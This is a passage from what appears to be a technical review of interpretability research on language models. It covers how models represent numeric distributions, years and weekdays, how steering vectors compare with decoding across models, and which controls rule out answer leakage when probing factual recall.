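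*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Llama 3.2. The prompts were lists of random numbers with a given mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution that produced the list. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied from 300 to 700, the states formed a curve.

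The researchers then tried to shift the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500 by moving the state halfway towards the centroid for 700. The mean reached 500, but the predictions became far more spread out than they should have been. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100, a difference that would not show up in the mean alone.

Decoding worked better than steering in this experiment. A linear classifier distinguished the nine means with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs, so no single direction represented a larger mean across the whole range. Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the centroid for a new combination of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate effects of the two, but the predictions didn't match the real centroids. Most fact vectors are also built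 by adding parts, which assumes that each part contributes independently.

The model in that experiment inferred the distribution from its prompt rather than recalling a fact. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied recalled dates, using Llama 2 7B's states at the end of the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books. The release years followed a curve, but the states indicated the year only roughly. On new titles, linear predictions explained 34% to 44% of the variance in features that each roughly correspond to a single decade.

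To change the year the model gave, Modell took the point on the curve for a target year, multiplied it by 100 and added it to the state at the end of the title. This made years near the target more likely. How well it worked depended strongly on the target. It worked best at layer 8 or 14 and no longer worked by layer 20. The method also needs far more data than centroids do, perhaps tens of thousands of examples for the largest models.

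Averaging should do less harm to ages than to years, because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) lists ages as a line and years as a helix in Llama-3.1-8B. Weekdays form a ring, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that distances along it match the model's behaviour better than straight-line distances do. But Gupta and colleagues concluded that the ring is seven separate states. When they moved an activation around the ring at an early layer, the output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday. Moving halfway towards the next day changed the time of day the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Seven centroids may therefore describe weekdays better than a continuous curve does.

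A researcher can test whether the states for different years follow a line or a curve by leaving out the middle years and predicting them from the outer ones. If the states for 1970 lie far from the point predicted from 1950 and 1990, straight lines and broad averages are unreliable. The mixtures of regions that Shafran and colleagues fit could follow a curve in short pieces, since each region has its own shape.

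### Results that don't carry over between models

*Steering off Course* measured how widely steering results vary between models, using 11 tasks such as naming capitals, forming past tenses and translating words. For each model and task, it compared accuracy with a steering vector to accuracy with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which steering reached a given fraction of the worked-example accuracy.

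| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Even the better figures are probably too high. For function vectors, the researchers tried eight multipliers and eight numbers of attention heads at every layer, or 2,048 settings in a 32-layer model. They reported the best score on a test of 50 word pairs, so some of the gain from searching is probably luck.

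The best settings also differed between models. In the original work on GPT-J, building a good function vector for capitals took about 10 attention heads. In one Mistral model, the vector had no effect with fewer than 128 heads and kept improving up to 512. Instruction-tuned models responded better than base models to function vectors but worse to task vectors. The researchers found no explanation in the models' architectures.

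These percentages don't apply directly to fact vectors, because a function vector for capitals has to work for every country, while a difference between two answer centroids only has to produce one answer. Rana's moves between centroids succeeded in all four of his models, but the depth at which they began to work varied by model. A researcher who reused one model's layer in another could wrongly conclude that the method fails.

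The study's third method, DoLa, is closer to factual recall. It favours answers whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the theory that factual knowledge emerges late. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, it raised accuracy from 26% to 32% for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and from 23% to 26% for Pythia. None of the other eight models improved, and three got worse. In the models the researchers examined, right and wrong answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so the rise did little to distinguish them.

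A fair test of a fact vector would choose the layer and multiplier on one set of facts, keep them fixed for another, and report every model tried. A failure would be stronger evidence against the vector if the search over layers and multipliers had been thorough. Even a success wouldn't show whether the vector works through one of the idle directions that Makelov and colleagues described. Decoding can't replace this test, because Nadaf's vectors steered models even when they didn't decode into sensible words.

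### Right answers without recall

Researchers call it leakage when clues in the question give away the answer without any recall. Each source of leakage needs its own control. The last column gives Rana's results, and those for new wordings and relations come from a point 90% of the way through the network.

| Source of the clue | Control | Rana's result |
|---|---|---|
| The same person in training and test questions | Put all questions about a person in one half | He split all his data this way |
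| Errors in the procedure itself | Shuffle the answers among facts | 6% to 8%, close to guessing |
| Spelling of the name or question | Decode from the question's text alone | 11% to 18% |
| Wording | Train on plain questions, test on rewordings | 85% to 94%, almost unchanged |
| Relation | Train on one relation, test on another | 76% to 91% |

The controls on wording and relation are convincing for the centroids late in the network. A decoder that only recognised citizenship questions and guessed a common country would have failed on films. Shuffling the answers alone wouldn't have revealed such guessing, because moving an answer from a film to a person breaks any link between a relation and its usual answers. Shuffling only within each relation would preserve that link and show how much it contributes.

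The control for names is weaker because it learned which spellings go with which countries from about half of Rana's subjects, while a language model is trained on far more names. The decoder already identified 20% to 55% of answers before the jump in readability, well above the scores from the text alone. Rana suggests that this early signal may come from information the model has about the name before it retrieves the fact. That information could be about Ponce himself, or only about people with names like his.

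If the model, rather than the decoder, infers "Argentina" from the surname, no control on the decoder can detect this, because the decoder has read the model's answer correctly.

To test how much the surname alone affects the result, researchers could give the model invented people with Spanish surnames and see how often the decoder returns "Argentina". They could also ask about real Argentines with non-Spanish surnames, such as Italian or Welsh ones. If the decoder returns "Argentina" much more often for these people than for invented people with the same surnames, the model must contain information about the individuals.
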